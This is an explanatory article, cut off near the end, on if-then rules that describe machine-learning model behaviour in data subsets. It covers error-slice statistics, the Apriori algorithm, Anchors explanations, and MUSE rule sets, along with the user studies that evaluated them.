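# If-then rules that describe how a model behaves in subsets of data

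## Rules, the subsets they pick out and the statistics attached to them

An if-then rule about a machine-learning model pairs a description of some inputs with a description of what the model does with them. One example is "if the question contains 'how many', the model is wrong 36% of the time". Engineers use such rules to find a model's weak spots, and researchers also use them to explain single predictions or describe what a component of a neural network responds to.

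Rules that describe subsets are needed because a single score doesn't show where a model's errors fall. A model that answers 88% of questions correctly may fail on half the questions of one kind and almost none of the rest, or its errors may be spread evenly. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) cite two problems in commercial software that an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. A program for detecting emotions in faces systematically failed on young children, and several programs for detecting gender had much higher error rates for women with darker skin.

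### Conditions, slices and two kinds of rule

The if-part of a rule consists of one or more conditions. A condition is a yes-or-no test on an input, such as "contains the word island" or "age is at least 50". The examples in a dataset that pass all of a rule's conditions make up the rule's slice.

A rule defines its slice by stated conditions rather than by the model's errors, so people can recognise the next member of the slice before they know how the model did on it. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (2023) points out that there is always a tenth of a dataset on which a model does worst. The existence of that tenth is therefore no sign that anything needs fixing.

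The then-part of a rule can be of two kinds. In a behaviour rule, it is something the model outputs or computes, whether or not that is correct. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example for a model that answers questions about photographs. When the researchers held one photograph fixed and varied the question, the model answered "2" about 95% of the time if the question contained the word "many". Checking this rule doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

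The then-part of an error rule is that the model tends to be wrong, so checking the rule requires a dataset with correct answers. Singla and colleagues found an error rule for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on photographs of purses. The classifier was wrong on 30.9% of all the purse photographs and on 41.8% of those in which a visual feature that looks to people like a buckle was weak or absent. The same if-part can appear in both kinds of rule. For example, "no buckle" could also be paired with the label the classifier gives such purses instead of "purse".

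### From shopping baskets to models

Rules of this form became a large research subject in the 1990s, when bar-code scanners began to give shops records of every purchase. *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases* (Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami, 1993) posed the problem of finding all "association rules" in such records. Its example was that 90% of the transactions that include bread and butter also include milk. Bread and butter form the if-part, milk is the then-part, and the 90% is the rule's confidence. In work on models, confidence is usually called precision, and it is the share of examples matching the if-part for which the then-part also holds.

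They also calculated each rule's support, the share of all transactions that contained the items in both parts of the rule. Confidence measured a rule's strength, and they used support to discard rules that rested on too few purchases to matter. They ran their program on 46,873 transactions from a large retailer, each listing the departments a customer had bought from. They required a support of at least 1% and a confidence of at least 50%. The program returned seven rules in under three minutes. One was that customers who bought tires also bought automotive services, with 98.80% confidence and 5.79% support.

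The same method finds error rules if we replace the shopper's basket with a question, the items in it with properties of the question, and "milk" with "the model is wrong". To measure support, Agrawal and colleagues counted the transactions that met both parts of the rule. In work on models, support usually means the size of the slice, which is the number of examples that meet the if-part whether or not the then-part holds. The word has that meaning from here on.

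### The basic statistics

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 120 wrong. Rule A has the single condition "contains 'how many'". It matches 100 questions, and the model gets 36 of them wrong. Rule B adds the condition that the correct answer recorded in the dataset is above 2. It matches 20 questions, and the model gets 14 of them wrong.

In this example, the dataset has N = 1,000 examples, and the model makes errors on E = 120 of them. The slice has n examples, and the model makes errors on e of them.

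| Statistic | Formula | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | n | 100 | 20 |
| Coverage | n / N | 10% | 2% |
| Error rate | e / n | 36% | 70% |
| Baseline error rate | E / N | 12% | 12% |
| Lift | (e / n) ÷ (E / N) | 3 | 5.8 |
| Error-rate difference | e / n − (E − e) / (N − n) | 26.7 points | 59.2 points |
| Error share | e / E | 30% | 12% |

The error rate shows how often the model fails in a slice, which is what most readers want to know first. It means little without the baseline error rate. An error rate of 36% is three times the baseline for a model that is wrong 12% of the time, but below the baseline for one that is wrong half the time. Lift divides the slice's error rate by the baseline, and error-rate difference subtracts the baseline from it. Because no slice can have an error rate above 100%, the maximum lift depends on the model. It is about 8.3 with a baseline of 12%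 and 2 with a baseline of 50%, so it is a poor idea to compare the lifts of rules for two models of very different quality.

The error-rate difference is the slice's error rate minus the error rate of everything outside it, but some papers subtract the baseline instead. The two results can differ widely when the slice is large. For purses without a visible buckle, Singla and colleagues report an increase of 10.94 points, which is the slice's error rate minus that of all purses. They also report that the slice holds 64% of the errors on purses. These figures imply that the slice contains about 47% of the purse photographs and that the error rate on the rest is about 21%. The difference between the slice and the photographs outside it is therefore nearly 21 points, almost double the reported increase.

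Error share is the fraction of all the model's errors that fall in a rule's subset. It equals coverage times lift. Rule A covers 10% of the questions, and the model's error rate on them is three times its overall rate, so they contain 30% of its errors. Even when a rule has a very high lift, the errors in its subset may barely affect the model's overall accuracy if the subset is tiny.

Precision equals the error rate for an error rule, since the then-part is that the model is wrong, but the two can differ for a behaviour rule. Suppose the invented model answers "2" to 60 of the 100 "how many" questions. The rule "if the question contains 'how many', the model answers '2'" then has a precision of 60%, though some of those 60 answers may well be correct.

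Fidelity describes a whole set of behaviour rules that together are meant to stand in for the model. It is the fraction of examples on which the rules give the same output as the model. If a short list of rules reproduces the model's answer on 870 of the 1,000 questions, its fidelity is 87%. Fidelity doesn't depend on the correct answers, so a rule set with perfect fidelity would reproduce all 120 of the model's mistakes.

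Error analysis software tends to show several of these numbers together. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models* describes a tool that displays each subgroup's error rate, its share of all errors and its number of examples. The tool for text classifiers presented in *iSEA* (2022) lists each rule with its support, error rate and p-value. The p-value is the probability that a gap this large between the slice's error rate and the baseline would arise by chance.

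### What an extra condition gains and loses

Rule B has all of Rule A's conditions plus one more, so every question that matches Rule B also matches Rule A. Adding a condition to a rule can therefore never enlarge its slice. The number of errors in the slice, and so the error share, can't increase either.

Adding a condition to a rule can raise or lower its error rate. The extra condition splits Rule A's 100 questions into the 20 with an answer above 2, where the error rate is 70%, and the other 80, where 22 errors make it 27.5%. Rule A's 36% is the weighted average of the two. Whenever a condition splits a slice into parts with different error rates, one part's rate is above the original and the other's is below it, and a search for error rules keeps the part with the higher rate. An added condition can also make a rule worse. In the retailer's data, the rule from tires to automotive services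 had a confidence of 98.80% and support of 5.79%. Requiring auto accessories as well as tires in the if-part lowered confidence to 98.29% and support to 1.47%.

Rule B is an improvement for some purposes. Someone who stops using the model on Rule B's slice loses 6 correct answers and avoids 14 wrong ones, whereas with Rule A they would lose 64 correct answers and avoid 36 wrong ones. But Rule B misses the 22 errors among the other "how many" questions, where the model still fails at more than twice its usual rate. Rule B also includes a condition on the correct answer, so an engineer with a marked dataset can apply it, but a person deciding whether to trust a new reply cannot, because they don't yet know the correct answer. Singla and colleagues make a similar distinction for images. They search separately among images that truly show a goldfish, for example, and images that the classifier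 labels "goldfish". Only the classifier's label is available when the classifier is in use.

The smaller slice also makes for a less certain estimate. The 1,000 questions are a sample of those that the model might face, and another sample would give somewhat different counts. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval. With p for the observed error rate and z = 1.96, it runs between the two values of

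(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The interval is about 27% to 46% for Rule A and 48% to 85% for Rule B. The intervals do not overlap, so there is decent reason to think that the model does worse on Rule B's slice. How much worse is uncertain, since the model might fail on half of such questions or on five in six. Rule B's interval is twice as wide because its slice has a fifth as many examples. These intervals also assume that somebody fixed the rule before counting. A search through thousands of candidates will favour rules whose figures are partly due to luck, so careful studies check the rules it returns on a holdout set, which is a set of examples used only for this check.

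Adding conditions can make a rule too specific. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a rule met by only one example is perfectly precise but useless. A rule can also be too broad. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, warn that a pattern such as "complex problem solving" might cover many of a language model's errors but also a great many correct answers, so nobody could act on it.

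Where to stop between these extremes depends on the use, and different formulas rank the rules differently. Ranking by lift puts Rule B first. Singla and colleagues rank slices by error rate multiplied by error share, which puts Rule A first, at 0.108 against 0.082 for Rule B. They also argue against ignoring slices where the model is right more often than not. In one of their examples, a slice has an error rate of 45.4% against a baseline of 20%. Someone who used that slice to predict failures would be wrong more often than right, but errors are still concentrated there. The same is true of Rule A, where the model answers 64% of questions correctly. Their rules are meant to guide an engineer's attention rather than to predict each failure.

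### Searching through too many rules

The trade-off is hard to manage because there are too many possible rules to list and compare. With 1,000 possible conditions, each testing for one word, there are 1,000 rules with a single condition, 499,500 with two, about 166 million with three and about 41 billion with four. Counting combinations of every length, m conditions give 2^m possible sets, and Agrawal and colleagues noted that m could easily exceed 1,000 in a supermarket. An ordinary collection of questions has a vocabulary of more than 1,000 words.

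The search is feasible because adding a condition never enlarges a slice. Suppose a search requires a support of at least 20, and only 8 of the invented questions both contain "how many" and mention a year. Then no rule that includes both conditions can reach 20, so the program can skip them all without counting their matches. With 1,000 conditions to choose from, that one count eliminates 998 rules with three conditions and nearly half a million with four.

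Agrawal and colleagues already used this reasoning in 1993. A year later, Agrawal and Srikant (1994), in *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules*, built an algorithm around it, which they named Apriori. It works in passes, and in the language of conditions a pass goes as follows:

1. The program takes the sets of conditions that had enough support in the previous pass. In the first pass it just counts each condition alone.
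2. It joins pairs of those sets that differ only in their last member, which produces candidates one condition longer.
3. It deletes any candidate that contains a shorter set without enough support.
4. It goes through the data, counts the support of the remaining candidates and keeps those above the minimum.

The passes stop when no candidate survives. In Agrawal and Srikant's example, with the conditions numbered 1 to 5, the sets of three with enough support are 123, 124, 134, 135 and 234. Joining these gives two candidates, 1234 and 1345. The program deletes 1345 because it contains 145, which is not on the list, and has only 1234 left to count. Earlier algorithms built their candidates while reading through the transactions, and a single transaction containing all five items would have led them to count five candidates. In Agrawal and Srikant's tests, Apriori and a variant of it beat the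 earlier algorithms by a factor of three on small problems and by more than ten on large ones.

If the minimum support is very low, or if nearly every example meets nearly every condition, this pruning removes few combinations and the count is exponential again. Pruning also works only with quantities that cannot grow when a slice shrinks, such as support or the number of errors in the slice, so a search may also require, for instance, at least ten errors. The error rate can grow, because a slice with an unremarkable error rate of 12% can contain a smaller one where the model is always wrong. A program that discarded every slice with a low error rate would never find that smaller slice.

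### Three meanings of "coverage"

In the table above, coverage is support as a share of all the data. *04.6 interpretable rules*, a textbook chapter, defines coverage the same way but also calls this share "support". In its example of a rule for predicting house values, 100 of 1,000 houses are big and in a good location, so a rule with those two conditions has a coverage of 10%.

Papers about errors often use "coverage" to mean the error share. Stringham and colleagues define it as the errors in a group divided by all of the model's errors, and *PRIME* (2023), which studies failures of image classifiers, uses it for the share of failing inputs that fall under the discovered patterns. Singla and colleagues, and Microsoft, write "error coverage", which makes the different meaning clearer. Rule A has a coverage of 10% by the textbook definition and 30% by Stringham and colleagues' definition.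 Stringham and colleagues' "error ratio" can also mislead, because it divides wrong answers by right ones. For Rule A it is 36 / 64, or 0.56, while the error rate is 0.36.

Methods that explain one prediction at a time use "coverage" in yet another sense. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) starts from a single input, such as the sentence "This movie is not bad", and generates many altered versions by swapping words for similar ones. Coverage is then the probability that a rule's conditions hold in an altered version. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search for rules, keeps the same framework. Calculating this kind of coverage for Rule A would require choosing a starting question and a way of altering it. The result may be a poor estimate of how often the rule would apply to questions people actually ask.

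### Association and cause

None of these statistics shows why the model fails. For example, in the retailer's data, auto accessories predict automotive services with 79.51% confidence, and automotive services predict auto accessories with 71.60% confidence. Both rules rest on the same purchases but point in opposite directions, so the arrow in a rule cannot mean that one purchase causes the other.

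People are more tempted to read a cause into a rule when it describes a model. Rule A might hold because the model cannot count, but it might also hold because most "how many" questions in the dataset came from one source with careless answer keys, or because they tend to come with cluttered pictures or long passages of text. Rewording the questions to "what is the number of" would be an easy test. If the error rate stayed at 36%, the words "how many" would not be the cause. Singla and colleagues say explicitly that their rules show which features of an image go along with failure. The missing buckle could be a feature the classifier relies on too heavily. For other classes, the feature was irrelevant and only tended to appear in the same photographs, such as food on a plate. The researchers leave it to people to decide which explanation applies, and they suggest a different remedy for each: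 masking buckles in some of the training pictures, or, for a dog breed that the classifier had tied to collars, adding pictures of the dogs without them.

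## Anchors: rules that fix a single prediction

An anchor is a behaviour rule that explains one prediction of a model. The input meets all of the rule's conditions, and as long as it still does, changing the rest of the input almost never changes the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues published the full method in 2018. Researchers still widely use it as a baseline for other explanation methods, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

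The rules about purses and shopping baskets came from counting examples in a fixed dataset. To find an anchor, a program instead makes altered versions of one input and runs the model on each. This requires no access to the model's inner workings, so it works for any model that someone can query.

### The "not bad" example

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a neural network to label sentences from reviews as positive or negative. It labelled "This movie is not bad" positive. To find out which words were enough for that label, their program kept some words and replaced others with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning. When the program kept "not" and "bad", the network labelled at least 95% of the altered sentences positive. The anchor is therefore "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". This rule does not apply to sentences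 that lack one or both words.

The researchers compared anchors with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), their own earlier method. LIME also alters the input and records the model's output, but it then fits a linear formula that gives each word a positive or negative weight. In the "not bad" sentence, "not" got a positive weight. Someone who applied that weight to a sentence with "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make a positive label more likely. The formula approximates the model for sentences close to the original, but it doesn't show how close a sentence has to be for the approximation to hold.

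Anchors for other models can be just as short. A part-of-speech tagger labelled "play" a noun whenever the previous word was a determiner, such as "a". A model of loan defaults predicted a bad loan whenever the applicant's credit score was 649 or lower. One anchor for a model that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested had five conditions: male, black, one to five prior offences, not married, and a crime not against property. Because race and sex featured prominently in the model's anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that using it for bail decisions would be unfair.

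### What the search maximises

Let x be the original input, f the model, and z a randomly altered version of x. For a rule A whose conditions x meets,

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A)

cov(A) = P(z meets A).

The task is to find the rule A with the highest coverage, cov(A), among the rules for which P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. The outer probability P is needed because the program can't run the model on every possible altered sentence and has to estimate precision from a sample. The value of δ limits the risk of accepting a rule whose true precision is below 95%.

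A rule that fits only one input is precise but useless, so the method searches for the rule that covers the most inputs among those that are precise enough. In their 2016 version, Ribeiro and colleagues looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough.

### How the search works

A sentence of 20 words has more than a million subsets of words, and testing each would take many runs of the model. The search builds rules up from nothing instead:

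1. It starts with the empty rule, which every altered version meets.
2. It extends each rule from the previous round by one condition that is true of the original input. "This movie is not bad" gives five candidates in the first round, one for each word.
3. It estimates which candidates have the highest precision and keeps the best ten.
4. If it is unclear whether a candidate reaches 95%, the program runs the model on more altered versions until the plausible range for the candidate's precision lies entirely above or below that mark.
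5. Among the candidates that pass, it remembers the one with the widest coverage. From then on it drops any candidate with no more coverage than that, since further conditions can only shrink coverage.
6. When no candidates remain, it returns the anchor it remembered.

Keeping several candidates at once is called beam search. The 2016 version kept only the best rule in each round, so it could not undo a bad early choice. For example, it could discard "not", which might look unpromising by itself but still belong to the best pair.

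The third step uses most of the model runs, and an algorithm called KL-LUCB keeps their number down. It comes from research on "bandit" problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and wants to find the best one in as few plays as possible. Here each candidate rule is a machine. A play is one run of the model on an altered input that meets the rule, and it counts as a win if the prediction stays the same.

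Suppose that after some plays the plausible range of precision is 55% to 75% for "not", 45% to 70% for "bad" and 10% to 30% for "movie". More plays on "movie" would be wasted because its upper limit is below the lower limits of the other two. The algorithm therefore plays "not", which has the highest estimate, and "bad", which has the highest upper limit among the rest. It stops when the lower limit of the word with the highest estimate is within 10 points of the highest upper limit among the others. The beam search uses a version of this procedure to separate the best ten candidates from the others.

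The search always ends, because the rule that lists every feature of the input is an anchor. The search may miss the widest anchor, because that anchor's conditions may have dropped out of the top ten in an early round. Each explanation in the 2018 paper took a few seconds to a few minutes.

### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors with a simulated user instead of people. They trained three kinds of model on each of three tables of data, which covered income, repeat offending and loans. The simulated user received the anchor for one example and applied it to every new example that met its conditions. Coverage in these results is the share of real test examples, rather than altered inputs, that meet the anchor's conditions.

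On the income data, where the models predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, anchors had a precision of about 96% and a coverage of 8% to 11%. On the repeat-offending data with a neural network, precision was 93.4% and coverage only 1.1%. The anchors were therefore reliable, but each applied to a small part of the data. Precision could fall slightly below 95% because the method's guarantee applies to the altered inputs it generates, whereas the test examples were real people.

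A simulated user who applied each LIME formula to every test example was right 66% to 81% of the time, depending on the data and model. A second simulated user relied on the formula only when it gave a probability above a threshold, which the researchers tuned so that the user's precision matched that of anchors. LIME then covered about twice as many examples as anchors on the income data and fewer than half as many on the loan data. No real user could set the threshold this way, because it required knowing the model's outputs on the test set.

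### Tests with people

The 26 participants in the user study were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. For each table, a participant looked at ten predictions without explanations, then one explanation, then two. After each stage, they predicted the model's output for ten new people. The researchers told them to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Precision is the share of their predictions that were right, and perceived coverage is the share of questions they answered with a prediction.

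| Participants saw | Income: precision | Income: perceived coverage | Repeat offending: precision | Repeat offending: perceived coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54.8% | 79.6% | 83.1% | 63.5% |
| One LIME explanation | 68.3% | 89.2% | 98.1% | 55.4% |
| One anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Two LIME explanations | 89.9% | 78.5% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
| Two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 95.8% | 45.4% |

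With one anchor on the income data, participants made no mistakes and took 13 seconds per prediction. With one LIME explanation, they took 28.5 seconds and were wrong almost a third of the time, but they answered twice as many questions. Multiplying the averages suggests that the LIME group predicted about 61% of all cases correctly and 28% wrongly, while the anchor group predicted 43% correctly and none wrongly. Which result is better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is.

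The other rows are less clear-cut. On the repeat-offending data, one LIME explanation gave the same precision as one anchor and more than twice the perceived coverage. On the income data, adding a second anchor lowered precision to 87%, slightly below the figure for two LIME explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues mention this exception to their otherwise high figures but don't explain it. The samples are also small. Each participant used anchors for one table and LIME for the other, so each figure for LIME or anchors is based on about 13 people and 130 questions, and the perfect score is based on fewer than 60 answers.

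Anchors did best in two further tasks, where participants predicted a model's answers to questions about a photograph. The participants' precision was 93% and 99% with an anchor, compared with 58% and 76% with LIME. Of the 26 participants, 21 preferred anchors.

A later experiment was less favourable to anchors. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five explanation methods, applied to text and tables, helped people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They found clear evidence that LIME helped with tables, but no such evidence for anchors. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) gives the participants' accuracy as 81.9% with LIME and 75.8% with anchors. Each figure has a margin of more than eight points, so they alone don't establish that LIME was better. The earlier and later experiments may also be compatible. If anchors mainly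 help people recognise when they cannot predict a model, overall accuracy will miss much of the benefit.

### Choosing several anchors that complement each other

One anchor leaves most of a model's behaviour unexplained, and several chosen at random may cover many of the same examples. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore chose anchors one at a time, always adding the one that covered the most new examples. On the repeat-offending data, a single anchor for a model built from 400 decision trees covered 4.8% of test examples on average, while ten anchors chosen this way covered about 50%. Ten anchors of average coverage could cover at most 48% even without overlapping, so the procedure must also have favoured anchors with unusually high coverage.

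Very few rules can sometimes describe how a model behaves on most of a dataset. In the 2016 experiments, two anchors covered 65% of the income data and 81% of a dataset on hospital readmissions. The models were complex but behaved simply for most people in the data.

### Narrow anchors and conflicting anchors

Anchors become long when a small change to the case would change the model's prediction. In one example from the income data, the model gave a 57% probability that a married man with a blue-collar job earned more than $50,000. Changing almost anything about him would have changed the prediction, and his anchor needed nine of the twelve recorded features, including his age range, race, country and education. Such a rule applies to hardly anyone else. It shows that the case is borderline but not which features matter most, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more informative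 here.

Two anchors can also contradict each other, if one person meets the conditions of both and the rules give different predictions. The 2018 paper called this possible but unlikely. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) repeated its set-up with four models on each of the three tables. It used a logic solver to look for pairs of anchors with different predictions whose conditions could both hold, and found some in all 12 combinations of model and table. They made up from 0.25% of the pairs with different predictions, for a random forest on the repeat-offending data, to 9.4%, for logistic regression on the loan data.

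This result concerns possible inputs. The solver ruled out contradictions such as a person with two ages, but it did not check whether anyone in the data, or anyone likely to exist, met both rules. High precision doesn't prevent conflicts, because the inputs that two anchors share may fall within the 5% of inputs on which each rule is allowed to be wrong. Someone who combines anchors into a guide to the whole model would still need a way to resolve these conflicts.

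### The choice of alterations

An anchor's precision depends on how the program alters the input. For a photograph of a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the parts named in the rule and pasted another photograph over the rest. Some of the resulting pictures showed parts of a beagle under water or with a human body, and the model still gave "beagle" a probability above 90%. It can therefore recognize a beagle without, for instance, the dog's legs in the picture. But an anchor with 95% precision on such pictures may have a different precision on ordinary photographs.

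For text, the published software differs from the 2018 paper. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that by default it replaces each word outside the rule, with probability one half, by the placeholder "UNK" instead of substituting similar words. The resulting sentences are often meaningless. The default search also minimises the number of words in the anchor instead of maximising coverage.

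With this way of altering text, the two goals are equivalent. Each word of the original survives with probability 1/2, so all k words of an anchor survive with probability (1/2)^k, which is 25% for any two words and 12.5% for any three. The shortest anchor therefore always has the widest coverage among altered texts, but coverage among real texts can be quite different. Lopardo and colleagues show a restaurant review whose anchor consists of "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". By the formula, about 6% of altered versions would contain all four words, but 12% of the real reviews in the dataset did.

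The same coin-flipping can remove an essential word from an anchor. Suppose a model labels a review positive exactly when it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly consists of those two words. But suppose "very" occurs m times and the rule fixes only "good". At least one "very" remains with probability 1 − (1/2)^m, which is 93.75% for four occurrences and 96.9% for five. At five, the rule "contains 'good'" passes the 95% threshold, and the search picks it because it is shorter. Applied to real reviews, this rule would wrongly predict a positive label for "The food is good". Lopardo and colleagues ran the default software 100 times on such reviews and found that most anchors omitted "very" when it occurred five times.

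An anchor can also omit features the model uses, because by definition it gives only one set of conditions that is enough for the prediction, and other sets may lead to the same output. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, built a model that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the anchor was just "good", while LIME gave weight to all three.

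Lopardo and colleagues also showed mathematically that for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word, an anchor first includes the words that contribute most to the positive label, under certain assumptions. In practice this held best for uncertain predictions. When a model is very confident, many short rules pass the 95% threshold and the software picks among them more or less at random, so two people who run it on the same prediction may get different explanations. On Yelp reviews, the overlap between the anchor and the most influential words, measured from 0 to 1, averaged 0.80 where the model's confidence was below 75%, but only 0.35 over all positive reviews.

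### Anchors for language models

Large language models make the search slow, because every altered text requires another run of the model. *MAnchors* reports an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment label from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. To reduce this time, the method reuses earlier work. Whenever the ordinary search explains an input, the program also stores an intermediate rule with a precision of about 80%. For a new input, it finds the most similar stored input and replaces the words in that input's rule with their closest counterparts in the new text. A rule about "best" from a film review might become a rule about "nice" in a sentence about a helpful person. The program then adds conditions in the usual way until precision reaches 95%.

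This cut the average time to 59 seconds and the number of model runs by 87%. The anchors became somewhat worse, averaging 5.4 conditions instead of 4.3 and a coverage of 9% instead of 10%. For models of tabular data, which already run much faster, the search was only about twice as fast.

Single words are also poorly suited to explaining models that respond to the meaning of a whole passage. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) replaces them with concepts, such as a topic in a review or an object in a picture. To vary a concept, the program uses a language model to rewrite the text with or without it, or an image generator to change the picture. In the paper's 2026 version, word-based anchors for DeepSeek-V3's labels on film reviews covered 4.7% of altered texts, while concept-based anchors covered 23.5%. For Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, switching to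 concepts raised coverage from 10.5% to 21.8% and precision from 75.4% to 93.1%.

These anchors are easier to apply, but they depend on a second model to make the alterations faithfully. Liu and colleagues used other models to check this and found that 95% to 98% of DeepSeek-V3's rewrites met the instructions. They also asked 18 graduate students to predict whether an image classifier would keep its label when the picture changed. When the students said it would, they were right 72% of the time with a concept-based anchor and 64% with an explanation that scored the importance of each concept.

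When a language model answers using documents retrieved by a search system, a rule can hold without exceptions. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) uses conditions such as "document 2 is among the sources". In its example, a model recommends treatments for long COVID based on three medical documents. Three documents allow only eight combinations, so a program can check them all. The model recommends an ineffective treatment in every combination that includes document 2, so the people who maintain the database know which document to examine.

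The number of combinations doubles with each added document, but one counterexample can eliminate several rules. If the model gives a good answer when given documents 2 and 3, then neither document alone, nor the two together, can guarantee a bad one. Rorseth and colleagues use this to skip combinations, much as Apriori does. Their rules are certain only for one question and one set of retrieved documents, whereas an anchor allows some exceptions so that it can cover a much larger range of possible inputs.

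## Rule sets that summarise a whole model: the bail-decision study

An anchor explains one prediction, and a collection of anchors may contain rules that contradict each other. Another approach is to search for one small set of behaviour rules that reproduces a model's output on as much of the data as possible. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced such a method, MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). Like most such methods, MUSE aims for high fidelity. A later experiment with rules about bail decisions tested whether that is enough to make a summary trustworthy.

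### Rules inside rules

MUSE arranges its rules on two levels. An outer rule defines a subset of the data, and the inner rules under it give the labels that the model assigns there. In a rule set from the bail experiment, one outer rule covers defendants who face a misdemeanour charge and have more than one previous arrest. An inner rule under it assigns the label "risky" to those who have been in jail before.

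Each rule has three parts, (q, s, c), where q is the outer conditions, s is the inner conditions, and c is the label for examples that meet both. Examples that no rule covers get a default label, which is the label the model most often gave to such examples in the training data. If several rules cover an example, it gets the label from the rule that agrees with the model most often. Apart from such ties, the order of the rules doesn't matter. In a decision list, which has the form "if, else if, else if", a reader can apply the tenth rule only after checking that the first nine don't apply.

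Copying the outer conditions into each inner rule would flatten a two-level set, so the nesting doesn't let the rules express anything new. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, a 2017 paper on a forerunner of MUSE, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues argue that the nesting helps the search reach high fidelity with fewer conditions. It also lets readers choose the regions. For example, a doctor who wants to know how a model that diagnoses depression treats people who smoke or exercise can enter those two features, and the program builds its outer rules only from them.

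### What the search rewards

The program scores a rule set R with a weighted sum of five terms, λ₁f₁(R) + … + λ₅f₅(R). They reward rule sets with

- few disagreements, where an example meets a rule but the model gives it a different label;
- few conditions, counting the outer conditions again for each inner rule;
- little overlap between rules, measured by the examples that meet two rules at once;
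- few features that appear in both an outer rule and its inner rules;
- wide cover, which is the number of examples that meet at least one rule.

The first four should be small, so the program subtracts each from an upper bound to turn it into a reward. A set with no rules would have no disagreements, conditions or overlaps, so adding a rule can raise only the reward for cover. The rule must cover enough new examples to outweigh its mistakes and length.

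Lakkaraju and colleagues also allowed at most 20 rules, five outer regions, and seven conditions in any outer or inner if-part. They used 5% of the data to choose the weights. They started each weight at 100 and lowered the weights in turn, stopping when, for example, the rules covered less than 95% of examples or more than 5% of examples matched several rules.

### Why the program settles for an approximation

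The candidate conditions come from Apriori, which returns every combination of conditions that holds for at least 1% of the examples. Any combination can serve as an outer or an inner if-part. If Apriori returns 1,000 combinations and the model has two labels, there are two million possible rules and more than 10^107 ways to choose 20 of them. The problem is also NP-hard, so there is no known method that always finds the best set in a reasonable time. The program uses a local search instead:

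1. It starts with the single rule that has the highest score.
2. It deletes a rule, or exchanges rules for a new candidate, whenever this raises the score by more than a tiny margin.
3. When no such change is left, it stores the result and repeats the search with the remaining candidates.
4. After four rounds, it returns the stored set with the highest score.

The score is submodular, which means a new rule adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. For such problems, this search provably reaches at least 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ) of the best possible score, where k is the number of hard limits and δ is a small number. With three limits, that is about a fifth.

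This guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the upper bounds make up nearly all of the score. With 1,000 combinations, the bound for disagreements is a million times the number of examples, while cover can add at most the number of examples. If the weights are similar, even an empty rule set scores more than 99% of the maximum. The evidence that MUSE works well therefore has to come from its experiments.

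### Fidelity and readers in the original tests

The main test used a neural network that diagnosed depression from the records of about 33,000 people. MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, whereas the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. An earlier method with single-level rule sets did as well as MUSE on the number of rules. MUSE's rules covered 95% to 98% of examples and rarely overlapped, though MUSE had been tuned for this.

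A fidelity of 80% means that the rules give a different output from the model for one patient in five. This figure is hard to judge without a baseline. If the model labels 80% of patients healthy, the one-line summary "everyone is healthy" would also have a fidelity of 80%. The rules are not especially short either, since twenty rules with 10 conditions each would contain 200 conditions, counting repeats.

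Lakkaraju and colleagues then gave 33 people rules from one of three methods and asked each person five questions. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her.

| Rules | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Single-level rule set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
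| MUSE, with regions chosen to fit the question (11 other people) | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

With about 11 people per method, the gap in accuracy between MUSE and the single-level set is roughly three answers. The differences in time are larger. Matching the regions to the question halved the time, but the researchers picked the right features, which a reader would normally have to do. In a separate survey, all 12 participants preferred MUSE to LIME for such questions.

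The researchers marked the answers against the rules, not the neural network, so the experiment tested whether people could read the rules correctly. Someone with a perfect score could still have been wrong about the network wherever the rules misdescribed it.

### Rare words and confident itemsets

MUSE does worse on text. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (Moradi and Samwald, 2020) attributes this to the search for frequent patterns. The most frequent words in a text rarely determine its label, and a minimum support of 1% would exclude any word that occurs in fewer than 60 of 6,000 questions.

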